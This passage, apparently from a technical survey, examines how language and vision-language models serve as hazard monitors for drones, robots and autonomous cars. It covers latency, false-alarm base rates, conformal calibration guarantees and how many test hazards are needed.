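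The theorem guarantees that the drone will reach the region the language model chooses, even if that region is a car park full of people. The guarantee also applies only after the fast detector raises an alarm. If the detector misses the burning debris, the system doesn't query the language model, and the drone can land in the fire.

The model also bases its verdict on the observation from the moment of the alarm. Another drone could land on the alternative pad while the model is still reasoning about an image that shows the pad empty. A longer delay makes such a change more likely, even if the planner has allowed for the delay.

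Only one fallback is certain to remain available in normal flight, and it may be the wrong one for the next anomaly. In simulation, the researchers therefore always planned for at least two fallbacks. They also found that simple fallbacks chosen by hand stayed reachable in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the drone moves exactly as its model predicts. On the real drone, air from the rotors reflected off the landing surface and pushed the drone upward, an effect the model did not include. The position-tracking system also had a blind spot above the blue box. The drone jumped slightly before landing there, which did no harm in that test.

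### An assumed delay and a measured one

To test the planner, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared between one and four seconds after the start. The drone had four possible landing regions: two grassy fields, a rooftop and a car park. A flight counted as a success if the drone safely reached the region the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Keeps recovery plans in normal flight | Allows for the delay | Successful recoveries |
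|---|---|---|---:|
| Simple planner | No | No | 15% |
| Earlier fallback planner | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The planner in the middle row always had somewhere to go, but it continued normal flight until the language model returned its verdict. In the published example, the drone could have reached the far fields when the alarm sounded. By the time the model selected one, the drone had flown too far to reach it and crash-landed in the attempt.

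AESOP's perfect score follows from its design, because the simulation kept the delay within the bound the planner assumed. The figures show how much a planner loses by ignoring a delay of this size, but not whether a real language model would respond within the bound.

The researchers took that bound, 1.5 seconds, from earlier work by others that queried GPT-4 with a conversational prompt. Their own average latency for GPT-4 with chain of thought was more than 12 times as long. It also far exceeded the simulation's 4-second planning horizon, and the method requires $T$ to be larger than $K$. A longer horizon would help only if the drone could keep its fallbacks open for 19 seconds, for instance by hovering. A fixed-wing aircraft or a car in moving traffic often could not keep them open that long.

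On the real drone, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead. They timed 500 queries and set $K$ to 4.3 seconds; 95 per cent of the answers arrived within that time. They also set the planning horizon to 10 seconds and limited the drone to 1 metre per second. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo had missed more of the dangerous anomalies than GPT-4 in the air-taxi test.

No answer exceeded the limit during the flights, but there were few flights. If later queries are like the 500 timed ones, about one in 20 answers will be late. A drone that raises ten alarms would then have a 40 per cent chance of at least one late answer if the delays are independent, but network trouble could delay several answers in a row.

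The theorem does not cover a late answer, and Sinha and colleagues leave open whether a program could choose a fallback when time runs out. An engineer could have the drone hover by default, as long as the planner has kept hovering available as a fallback. For an aircraft that can't hover, someone would have to choose the default without information about the anomaly.

### Reasoning before the alarm

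FORTRESS, the 2025 system that compares scenes with named harms, does most of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. A foundation model lists the failure modes when the robot enters a new area or even before it sets out, and a program then sets their distance thresholds by conformal prediction. (The paper calls this cosine distance "sim", although a smaller value means a closer match.)

FORTRESS also looks for fallback locations. An engineer describes a type of location, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". Molmo, a VLM that can point to locations in images, marks suitable roofs in the camera image. FORTRESS then uses a depth measurement to convert the marks into 3D positions, which the robot stores for later.

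Ganai and colleagues timed each step on a drone.

| Step | When | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---:|
| Find landing places with Molmo | Before the alarm | 5.82 |
| List failure modes, depending on the model | Before the alarm | 3.68 to 15.65 |
| Set the thresholds, depending on the embedding model | Before the alarm | 3.91 to 5.43 |
| Compare surroundings with the failure modes | After the alarm | 0.011 |
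| Plan a route | After the alarm | 1.28 |

The comparison after the alarm gives every position $x$ a score for each failure mode $\phi$. With $\omega_x$ as the description of everything within a fixed radius of $x$, the score is

$$\theta_\phi(x)=\Delta_\phi-d_\phi(\omega_x),$$

where $d_\phi$ is the distance to the failure mode and $\Delta_\phi$ is its threshold. A positive score marks a position as unsafe. With the invented numbers used earlier, a position near a person on a ladder scores $0.60-0.52=0.08$ and is off limits, while one near an empty ladder scores $0.60-0.66=-0.06$, so the robot may pass.

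The planner then searches for a route $\tau$ to one of the stored landing places that solves

$$\min_{\tau}\;\max_{h}\;\max_{x\in\tau}\;\theta_h(x),$$

where $h$ runs over all the failure modes and ordinary collisions. It rates each route by its worst point under its worst hazard, and a route is acceptable only if that value is zero or less. One very safe stretch can't compensate for a short flight through smoke. To find a route, the program grows a tree of short, random moves from the robot's position and cuts off any branch that enters an unsafe region. If no branch reaches the first landing place, it tries the next one.

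Ganai and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to have a drone land on city roofs, some occupied by people, vehicles or traffic cones. FORTRESS found and followed a safe plan in over 90 per cent of cases. A planner based on AESOP avoided collisions but didn't account for what the objects were, and it flew close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. A third planner stayed 4 metres away from every detected object and often found no route at all. The researchers gave the other two planners the landing sites Molmo had identified, so the differences came from how the planners treated the objects. But every trial started after the alarm had sounded, so the experiment didn't test whether the alarm would come in time.

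The route starts from where the vehicle was when the alarm went off. In the 1.28 seconds that planning takes, a car at 15 metres per second travels 19 metres from that point, while a hovering drone stays there. AESOP's shared opening commands could address this problem, although Ganai and colleagues did not combine the two methods.

Preparing early also means that some information is old by the time the robot needs it. People may have walked onto a roof since Molmo marked it as empty. FORTRESS partly corrects for this by checking the surroundings again and planning a new route. In one simulated example, the drone abandoned a landing spot on the ground because a skydiver was coming down there, and flew to a building instead. But FORTRESS keeps the same fixed distance from every hazard of a given kind, so it doesn't account for wind carrying smoke towards the drone.

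### How much depends on the embedding model

The best single embedding model was only slightly more accurate on average than o3-mini, so FORTRESS's clearer advantage is speed. The methods also differed widely in the share of hazardous descriptions they classified as safe, which the averages don't show. The table lists this share for each method.

| Method | Boat | Vehicle | ANYmal robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
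| Failure modes, Voyage AI embeddings | 3% | 19% | 41% |
| Failure modes, Qwen2 embeddings | 22% | 35% | 18% |
| Failure modes, OpenAI embeddings | 28% | 17% | 49% |
| Prompting o3-mini | 21% | 27% | 5% |

On the real robot's data, o4-mini missed no hazards but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the safe descriptions. Qwen2 wrongly flagged only 2 per cent.

Missing a hazard is worse here than in a system that only raises alarms, because the planner treats the area around the hazard as free and may send the robot through it. A proof in the paper shows that the robot will stay out of the marked regions if its path-following error is small enough, but the proof does not cover hazards that the embedding model failed to mark.

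A test on one type of robot is a poor guide to performance on another. On synthetic drone scenes, with failure modes listed by language models, OpenAI's embeddings consistently had an AUROC above 0.95. On the ANYmal data, the same embeddings missed almost half of the hazards. The two figures measure different things, and an engineer could lower the miss rate by moving the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. The engineer would also need examples of hazards from the new setting to know that the threshold needed moving.

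### A VLM twice a second

Another approach is to make the VLM faster. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes running a VLM once or twice a second alongside a car's normal software and letting it hand control to a separate fail-safe system. The VLM is Cosmos-Reason1-7B, an NVIDIA model for robotics. The unoptimised version took about 25 seconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. The researchers cut this to about half a second with a more efficient way of computing attention, a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, and compression.

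Quantization compresses a network by storing its weights less precisely. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. The researchers compared three formats on clips from a British hazard perception test for learner drivers. The VLM received five frames covering five seconds and had to answer "Normal" or "Anomaly".

| Weight format | Time per answer (s) | Hazards flagged (of 66) | False alarms (of 180) |
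|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.485 | 51 | 84 |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 0.787 | 50 | 81 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 0.436 | 7 | 18 |

NF4 reduced latency by 0.05 seconds, but recall fell from 77.3 to 10.6 per cent. Most clips contained no hazard, so NF4 still had the highest accuracy of the three by rarely raising an alarm, and a monitor that always output "Normal" would have been even more accurate.

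An engineer could easily have missed this problem, because NF4 had found slightly more anomalies than INT8 on still images of road damage. The researchers conclude that nobody should use NF4 for video. The prompt may also have contributed. NF4's good result on still images came with a long, structured prompt, and its recall on those images fell from 47.0 to 5.7 per cent when the prompt was shortened. Either way, engineers need to test the exact combination of model, compression, prompt and input that they plan to use.

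The paper's summary attributes the half-second answers to NVFP4, a different 4-bit format, but the published tests include no accuracy figures for it. The measured time of 0.485 seconds came from the 16-bit version. That version also raised false alarms on 47 per cent of the harmless cases, so only 38 per cent of its alarms were genuine. The researchers set a goal of at least 80 per cent and describe it as met, based on a result of 82.8 per cent for still images. But 79 per cent of those images showed damage, so flagging every image would have scored almost as well.

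The car would also take longer to react than the VLM takes to answer. In the video test, a new five-second window began every two seconds. A hazard that appears just after one window closes can go unchecked for two seconds until the next one closes, and the answer takes another half-second. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 37 metres in that time, compared with 7 metres during the calculation alone. The researchers also suggest requiring several alarms in a row to reduce false ones, which would add to the delay. They say the VLM must not be the only safety layer until it finds at least 90 per cent of hazards, and they have not yet tested it in a car.

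### Training a small model on a VLM's verdicts

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the VLM from the car. It uses the VLM only during training, to label every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or unsafe. A small classifier then learns to reproduce those labels.

The classifier works on a compressed description $z_t$ of the scene, which comes from a world model, a network trained to predict how the scene will change. It converts $z_t$ into a margin $g(z_t)$ that is positive for safe scenes and negative for unsafe ones. To look ahead, the program lets the world model imagine the next 50 steps, or five seconds, and adds up the margins:

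$$V(z_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{50}\gamma^k g(z_{t+k})$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can give less weight to the distant future. A car approaching a stopped school bus may have a positive margin now but a negative $V$, because the imagined future contains a violation.

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE on three rules in CARLA: yield to an emergency vehicle coming from behind, follow the temporary layout of a construction zone, and stop for a school bus. Each rule had a main scenario and a variant with a different appearance, for which LSRE received only ten training clips. They compared LSRE with GPT-5-mini, which judged each frame through a cloud connection.

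| | GPT-5-mini | LSRE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, main scenarios | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Recall, main scenarios | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, variants | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Recall, variants | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Median delay | 2.917 s | 0.009 s |
| Distance at 15 m/s | 44 m | 0.14 m |

LSRE is about 300 times as fast but three to five percentage points less accurate. In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, it wrongly flagged 8.29 per cent of frames. A filter that changes the verdict only when the margin clearly crosses a limit reduced this to 0.98 per cent, which is still about 18 seconds of false warnings.

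LSRE also appeared to warn much earlier. On average, its first alarm preceded the marked start of the danger by 1.5 seconds with emergency vehicles, 3.3 seconds in construction zones and 2.8 seconds with school buses. GPT-5-mini's lead was under half a second in all three. However, any early alarm counts towards this lead, even a mistaken one. The published figures for the main scenarios imply that LSRE flagged between 6 and 25 per cent of the safe frames, depending on the rule, while GPT-5-mini flagged less than 2 per cent. Some of these flags were probably correct early warnings of a hazard a few seconds away, but the lead times don't separate those from errors.

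The main drawback is a loss of generality. A VLM can at least attempt to judge a scene that nobody planned for. LSRE learned three rules from labelled examples, so a landing drone with a similar classifier could not be expected to recognise burning debris unless its training had included fires. A fast classifier suits hazards that engineers can name and simulate, while a slower model would still have to handle the rest.

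### Fast and slow models in Waymo's cars

Waymo uses a similar division of labour on public roads. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a driving model in which a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for rapid reactions, and a "Driving VLM" handles complex semantic reasoning. Waymo (2026) again described fast processing for real-time control and a VLM for deliberate reasoning about rare situations.

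Cars now use the hybrid design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said the fast component is needed for situations such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter".

Unlike in AESOP, the fast encoder and the VLM in a diagram that Waymo presented in 2026 both feed a third component, the world decoder, which produces the driving actions. The VLM's outputs include embeddings as well as written rationales, so it could influence the driving without first writing out an answer. Waymo also lists a safety check that runs while the car is driving. In *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the 2025 post, bengravell adds that the onboard models are smaller "students" trained from larger "teachers", which resembles LSRE's approach to saving time.

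Other developers put more trust in a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation.

Waymo had reasons to present its design favourably. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published its 2025 description after fatal incidents involving pets had drawn criticism. The 2026 post was meant to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to safe driving. These accounts explain what each component is for, but they omit what an outsider would need to know to assess the slow component, the VLM: how long it takes, how often it runs, how often it is wrong,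 and what the car does if its output is late. They also leave unclear whether the VLM can trigger a fallback by itself.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show how much the VLM contributes. The company reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of serious crash, over more than 170 million driverless miles. Those figures are for the whole system, and nobody has published a comparison with the VLM switched off. The flood recall doesn't show the VLM's contribution either. Waymo had described the two-part design four months before one of its cars drove into the water, but it did not disclose whether the VLM misjudged the flood, recognised it too late or had no influence on the decision.

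## Calibration, false alarms and statistical guarantees

Researchers usually test monitors on datasets with many hazards so they can measure how many a monitor detects. Hazards are much rarer in ordinary operation, which lowers the share of alarms that are genuine.

### Rare hazards and frequent alarms

Suppose a monitor checks the drone's camera image twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour, and has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It then flags about 360 harmless frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 shows a hazard, an hour of flight contains 0.72 hazardous frames on average, and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of them flags 0.65. With $\pi$ as the share of frames that are hazardous, the share of alarms that are genuine is

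$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}=\frac{0.0001\times0.9}{0.0001\times0.9+0.9999\times0.05}\approx0.002,$$

or about 0.2 per cent.

Better detection hardly changes the share of alarms that are genuine. Even if a monitor caught every hazard, only 0.2 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or less than one false alarm an hour. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

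In the earlier delivery example, diverting is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above about 1 per cent, so a drone with this monitor should ignore a single alarm.

### Clusters of frames and a second check

Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. If a garden chair stays in view for five seconds and the monitor flags all ten frames, the operator is interrupted once. At that cluster length, 360 flagged frames an hour cause 36 interruptions. But hazards stay in view too, and if each one lasts ten frames, a hazard appears about once every 14 hours and the share of genuine interruptions is still 0.2 per cent. The share improves only if false alarms last longer than real ones. If each false alarm lasted 50 frames, there would be about seven an hour, and 0.9 per cent of interruptions would be genuine.

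Clustering also weakens the common remedy of waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive harmless frames would all trigger alarms with probability $0.05^3$, or about once an hour. But if the chair triggers an alarm in every frame that shows it, waiting removes only the isolated errors.

A second check, such as AESOP's slow language model, can help more. Suppose the second model has the error rates that GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting had on air-taxi anomalies, a TPR of 0.89 and an FPR of 0.10, and that its errors are independent of the first detector's. Each hour, 36 false alarms and 0.58 genuine ones would remain, so 1.6 per cent of alarms would be genuine. That is just enough to justify a diversion in the delivery example. However, the two stages together would catch 80 per cent of hazardous frames, down from 90 per cent with the first detector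 alone.

Assuming that the two detectors' errors are unrelated is optimistic, because a scene strange enough to trigger the first may also confuse the second. Query time is also a limit. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds per answer in the AESOP timings, so 360 separate queries would take almost two hours for every hour of flight. Sending one query per ten-frame cluster would reduce that total to 11 minutes.

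### Split conformal prediction

These calculations treat the error rates as known. Conformal prediction gives engineers a way to keep one of them below a chosen level without knowing how the scores are distributed. The split version, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as simpler, cheaper to compute and more common in practice than the full version, starts like the simple quantile method, with the sorted scores of $n$ held-out examples (the calibration set). For an error level $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

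$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 99 scores from nominal landings and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is $100\times0.9=90$. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the 90th smallest.

This works because, if nothing sets a new nominal landing apart from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent (ties can only lower it). The assumption that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely is called exchangeability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it, but independence is not required.

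The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case. With 200 held-out landings and an error level of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 191st smallest score instead of the 190th, which the simple quantile gave. The correction matters more when there is little data. With fewer than 19 examples at the same error level, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the method sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

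Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that the guarantee holds under its assumptions however poor the score is, but that its usefulness depends mainly on the score. If the monitor used random numbers as scores, it would flag 10 per cent of pads whether they were clear or burning.

The 10 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With any one set, the monitor's actual false positive rate may be higher or lower. This rate follows a known beta distribution, and with 99 scores it lies between about 5 and 17 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. With 1,000 scores it is typically between 8 and 12 per cent, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about that size.

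The guarantee can hold even when frames are correlated, if engineers calibrate on whole runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* does this for the action-consistency check in Sentinel, so its bound covers the chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. Park and colleagues use a threshold that changes during a run. They average the scores at each step across 30 per cent of the calibration runs, then use the other 70 per cent to determine how far a normal run rises above that average. Both methods require the runs to be exchangeable, but not the frames within a run.

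With such a bound at $\alpha=0.05$, a company making 100 ordinary deliveries a day should expect up to about five needless interruptions daily. Lowering the bound to one interruption per 1,000 ordinary deliveries requires at least 999 calibration flights.

### Averages, labels and individual inputs

Many conformal methods output a set of plausible labels. For a hazard monitor, the set may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm if the set contains "unsafe". An error occurs when the true label is missing from the set.

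The basic guarantee, called marginal, limits the error rate averaged over all inputs, so it gives weak protection against rare hazards. If 2 per cent of landing approaches are hazardous, a monitor that always outputs "safe" satisfies a 90 per cent guarantee.

A label-conditional guarantee limits the errors for each true label separately. For hazards, it requires

$$P\big(\text{unsafe}\notin \hat C(X)\mid Y=\text{unsafe}\big)\le\alpha,$$

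where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the true label and $\hat C(X)$ the set of plausible labels. Engineers obtain it by calibrating each label on its own examples, so they need recorded hazards. They may not need many. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, built a driver-alert system that forecasts how nearby cars will move and computes a safety score from the forecast distance between cars. It compares a new score with the scores of known unsafe situations and issues a warning unless the new one looks safer than nearly all of them. In tests on driving data and a grasping robot, the miss rate stayed within the guarantee, and false alarms were below 1 per cent in many of the set-ups.

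There is a minimum, though. With $N$ unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate that the method can enforce is $1/(N+1)$, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. Its quadcopter experiments used 25 unsafe flights, which gives 3.8 per cent. Demanding less than the data allow is costly in false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning rule uses only the ranking of the scores, and guarantees a miss rate of $\epsilon$ from $T$ unsafe examples, its false positive rate is at least

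$$1-(1+T)\,\epsilon.$$

With nine unsafe examples and a guaranteed miss rate of at most 5 per cent, the rule has to flag at least half of all safe situations.

FORTRESS calibrates its thresholds only on safe data, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not misses.

A person standing under the drone would want a guarantee for that landing, in that weather and on that roof, which neither average provides. An input-conditional guarantee would limit the error rate at every input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain how this differs from an average guarantee with the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95 per cent of patients overall and for none of those under 25, as long as they are right more often for everyone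 else. Similarly, a drone's monitor could meet its target over a year and still miss every hazard in snow.

Useful input-conditional guarantees are impossible without further assumptions. A camera image will almost never match a calibration image exactly, so unless similar images can be assumed to have similar outcomes, the calibration data give no information about the outcome for that image. Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs that, for numerical predictions, a method with such a guarantee must output ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that does not recur exactly. By the same reasoning, a monitor with two labels would have to include "unsafe" in nearly every answer.

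Requiring the guarantee only for groups of cases above a certain size is almost as demanding. Barber and colleagues show that if every group with at least a share $\delta$ of the cases must have an error rate of at most $\alpha$, no method does much better than lowering the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$. For a miss rate of at most 5 per cent in every group containing at least a tenth of the hazards, the overall rate must be 0.5 per cent, which requires at least 199 recorded hazards instead of 19. Engineers need fewer recorded hazards if they name the groups beforehand, for example day, dusk and snow, and calibrate each one separately, although each group still needs its own.

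### Calibrating two vision-language models

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies label-conditional calibration to two open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The monitor checks a car's plan before the car carries it out. The VLM receives a front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and a prompt to judge whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision.

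The data came from 90 simulated drives in CARLA, built from 30 scenarios with suddenly braking cars, pedestrians on the road or walls. All drives of a scenario went either to calibration or to the final test, so the test scenarios were new to the monitor. The method has four steps:

1. A simple classifier learns to estimate the probability of a collision from the VLM's internal state just before it answers. This replaces the probability that the VLM itself assigns to "unsafe".
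2. A program compresses the internal states to two dimensions, so that similar scenes lie close together.
3. For each label $y$, the program computes a local threshold $\hat q_{\text{loc},y}(x)$, giving more weight to calibration scenes near the current scene $x$.
4. Separate calibration frames supply a correction $\hat q_{\text{corr},y}$ for each label, found with the usual rank formula. The final threshold is $\hat q_{\text{loc},y}(x)+\hat q_{\text{corr},y}$.

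Step 3 approximates a guarantee for each input, but the formal guarantee, from step 4, covers only the average for each label. The target was to catch 90 per cent of unsafe paths. The test set had 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe. The table shows results for the full method, the unmodified VLMs and versions of the method with one part changed.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged, Qwen | Unsafe paths flagged, Cosmos | Safe paths flagged, Qwen | Safe paths flagged, Cosmos |
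|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified VLM | 4.6% | 39.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 88.4% | 51.8% | 44.5% |
| VLM's own probabilities, no classifier | 99.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| No extra weight for similar scenes | 77.5% | 80.5% | 27.7% | 30.4% |
| Same correction for both labels | 70.9% | 66.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

The unmodified Qwen model missed more than 95 per cent of the collisions, so its answers were almost useless as warnings. Calibration brought both models close to the target, but they then flagged about half of the safe paths. In this test, where 16 per cent of the frames were unsafe, about a quarter of the alarms were genuine. If only one frame in 10,000 were unsafe, about one in 5,800 of Qwen's alarms would be genuine.

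Calibration moves a threshold but can't add information that the score lacks. In the third row, which uses the VLMs' own probabilities, the monitor could reach its target only by flagging nearly everything. The classifier in step 1 extracted more information from the same models, but it was trained on 2,615 labelled unsafe frames and the correction used another 856, so the calibrated monitor is not zero-shot.

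It also isn't clear that weighting similar scenes helped the monitor tell safe from unsafe paths. The full method's balanced accuracy is 0.69 with Qwen and 0.72 with Cosmos, compared with 0.75 for both without the weighting. The weighting may mainly have made alarms more frequent, which a lower threshold would also do.

The set contained both labels for 38 per cent of frames with Qwen and 34 per cent with Cosmos. Marques and colleagues suggest responding differently to these ambiguous cases. A car might slow down for them and brake hard only when the set contains just "unsafe". That would make the many false alarms less disruptive without reducing their number.

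### When future cases differ from the calibration data

The main objection to conformal guarantees is that they assume future cases resemble the calibration data, but engineers install these monitors because they expect cases that don't. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the usual assumption that training, test and operating data share one source. They note that an autonomous system's behaviour changes during its lifetime through faults, new user needs and cyber-attacks. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the calibration scores must be representative of those the system encounters in deployment.

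How damaging this is depends on which error the guarantee limits. A bound on false alarms only requires future nominal flights to resemble past ones. A fire on the pad doesn't violate that assumption, but the bound doesn't limit the chance of missing the fire. A bound on misses requires future hazards to resemble those in the calibration data, and that assumption is much harder to defend. If the calibration hazards were all parked drones, the guarantee doesn't cover burning debris.

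Calibration data and deployment data can stop being exchangeable over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot on the highest smoothed score in each run. It warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave all shift the data, so its guarantee no longer strictly holds. Park and colleagues calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, and accept that exchangeability is only approximate there.

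When Marques and colleagues tested their monitor in CARLA without the extra weight for similar scenes, it caught only 77.5 and 80.5 per cent of unsafe paths, although its guarantee under exchangeability was 90 per cent. Its miss rate was about twice the guaranteed limit. They acknowledge that correlated frames break exchangeability and that the change of scenarios also affected the results. They argue that the full method still reached adequate coverage in practice, but they also found that the results were sensitive to the settings for steps 2 and 3, so other scenarios might need other settings.

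One reply to the objection, from Luo and colleagues, is that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it seems. Moments from a single drive are not independent, but each one alone can be exchangeable with calibration moments from randomly chosen drives. The guarantee then holds for each moment, although several misses may occur together. They consider this good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, the misses could be scattered, or every drone in the fleet could miss its hazards on the first snowy morning of winter. In Luo and colleagues' two driving datasets, misses were not highly correlated.

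This protects the method against correlation, but not against a change in the source of the data. Luo and colleagues propose recalibrating when the source changes. Most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples, a number that is reasonable to collect for a gripper that drops boxes but not for a drone near fires. Someone must also first notice that the data have changed.

Engineers can instead correct for a change they understand. Suppose half the calibration flights were in daylight and half at dusk, but 90 per cent of winter flights are at dusk. Each dusk flight gets a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$ and each daylight flight a weight of $0.1/0.5=0.2$, and the engineers set the threshold from the weighted ranking. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this restores the guarantee if the ratio is known and the right answer for each input hasn't changed. Weighting can't help with a kind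 of scene missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples to weight.

For gradual drift there is a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon_i$ measure how far the source of calibration example $i$ differs from the source of the new case, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and let $\tilde w_i$ be the weight of that example. The probability of a correct result is then at least

$$1-\alpha-2\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

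With 99 equally weighted examples, $\alpha=0.1$ and every $\epsilon_i$ at 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90 to about 80 per cent. If every $\epsilon_i is 0.46, no guarantee remains. Giving recent flights more weight shrinks the sum if older flights are less representative, but also leaves fewer effective examples, so the actual error rate varies more. Nobody knows the $\epsilon_i$ exactly. An operator could reasonably guess them for a slowly ageing camera, but could hardly do so for the first fire.

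### What small tests can establish

Engineers can also test the finished monitor on new hazards without relying on theoretical guarantees. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of hazards tested. The language model in the 2023 CARLA test detected 46 of 50 anomalies, or 92 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the detection rate is about 81 to 97 per cent, so the true miss rate could be between 3 and 19 per cent. This calculation treats the 50 anomalies as independent, although many were variants of the same billboard or truck.

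The miss rate is also uncertain when a monitor catches every hazard in a test. A monitor that misses a share $p$ of hazards catches all $n$ independent hazards with probability $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, we need enough hazards to bring this probability down to 0.05 or less, which is about $3/p$ hazards when $p$ is small. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for drug trials in which no patient was harmed, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied.

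| Miss rate to rule out | Hazards needed with no miss | Hazards needed with one miss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Sentinel caught all ten failures of a real robot pushing a chair, but a sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

These numbers are consistent with the conformal result that 30 hazards are enough for a 5 per cent guarantee, because that guarantee is an average over all the sets of 30 that engineers might have recorded. Suppose they set the threshold just low enough to flag all 30 recorded hazards. A new hazard escapes only if it scores lower than all of them, which has an average probability of 1/31, or 3.2 per cent. For the particular threshold they end up with, there is a 21 per cent chance ($0.95^{30}$) that the miss rate is above 5 per cent, because that happens whenever none of the 30 comes from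 the hardest-to-detect 5 per cent of hazards. A regulator who has to approve one particular monitor would want evidence about that monitor's own miss rate. Luo and colleagues use a general inequality that requires about 600 hazards to establish a 5 per cent miss rate for a fixed monitor. The exact calculation requires only 59 if the monitor misses none.

Frames from the same scene provide less information than frames from separate hazards because their results are correlated. Suppose a test has 300 hazardous frames in 30 clips of ten, and the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip is 0.5. The frames then carry about as much information as $300/(1+9\times0.5)\approx55$ independent ones. The 2,489 unsafe frames in the calibration study come from fewer than 30 scenarios, so its percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,489 independent frames.

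The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports a RAND study. The 170 million miles behind Waymo's published crash comparison would be too few even with no deaths. The RAND study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

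A monitor is easier to test than a whole vehicle because engineers can stage hazards instead of waiting for them. They can easily simulate three hundred landing pads with fires, parked drones and other obstacles. But the resulting bound applies only to hazards like those simulated, so, like the conformal guarantee, it assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to compute it.

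## The argument for zero-shot judgement, premise by premise

Calibration sets and staged tests cover only hazards that somebody thought to include. The appeal of a large pretrained model is that it might also judge the others, without any examples from the machine's developers. Trusting such a judgement requires five premises:

1. The model's broad training covers situations that are new to the controller.
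2. The model can apply that knowledge to a particular scene.
3. It receives an accurate account of the scene.
4. It has enough information about what this machine can and can't do.
5. Its mistakes don't coincide with the controller's.

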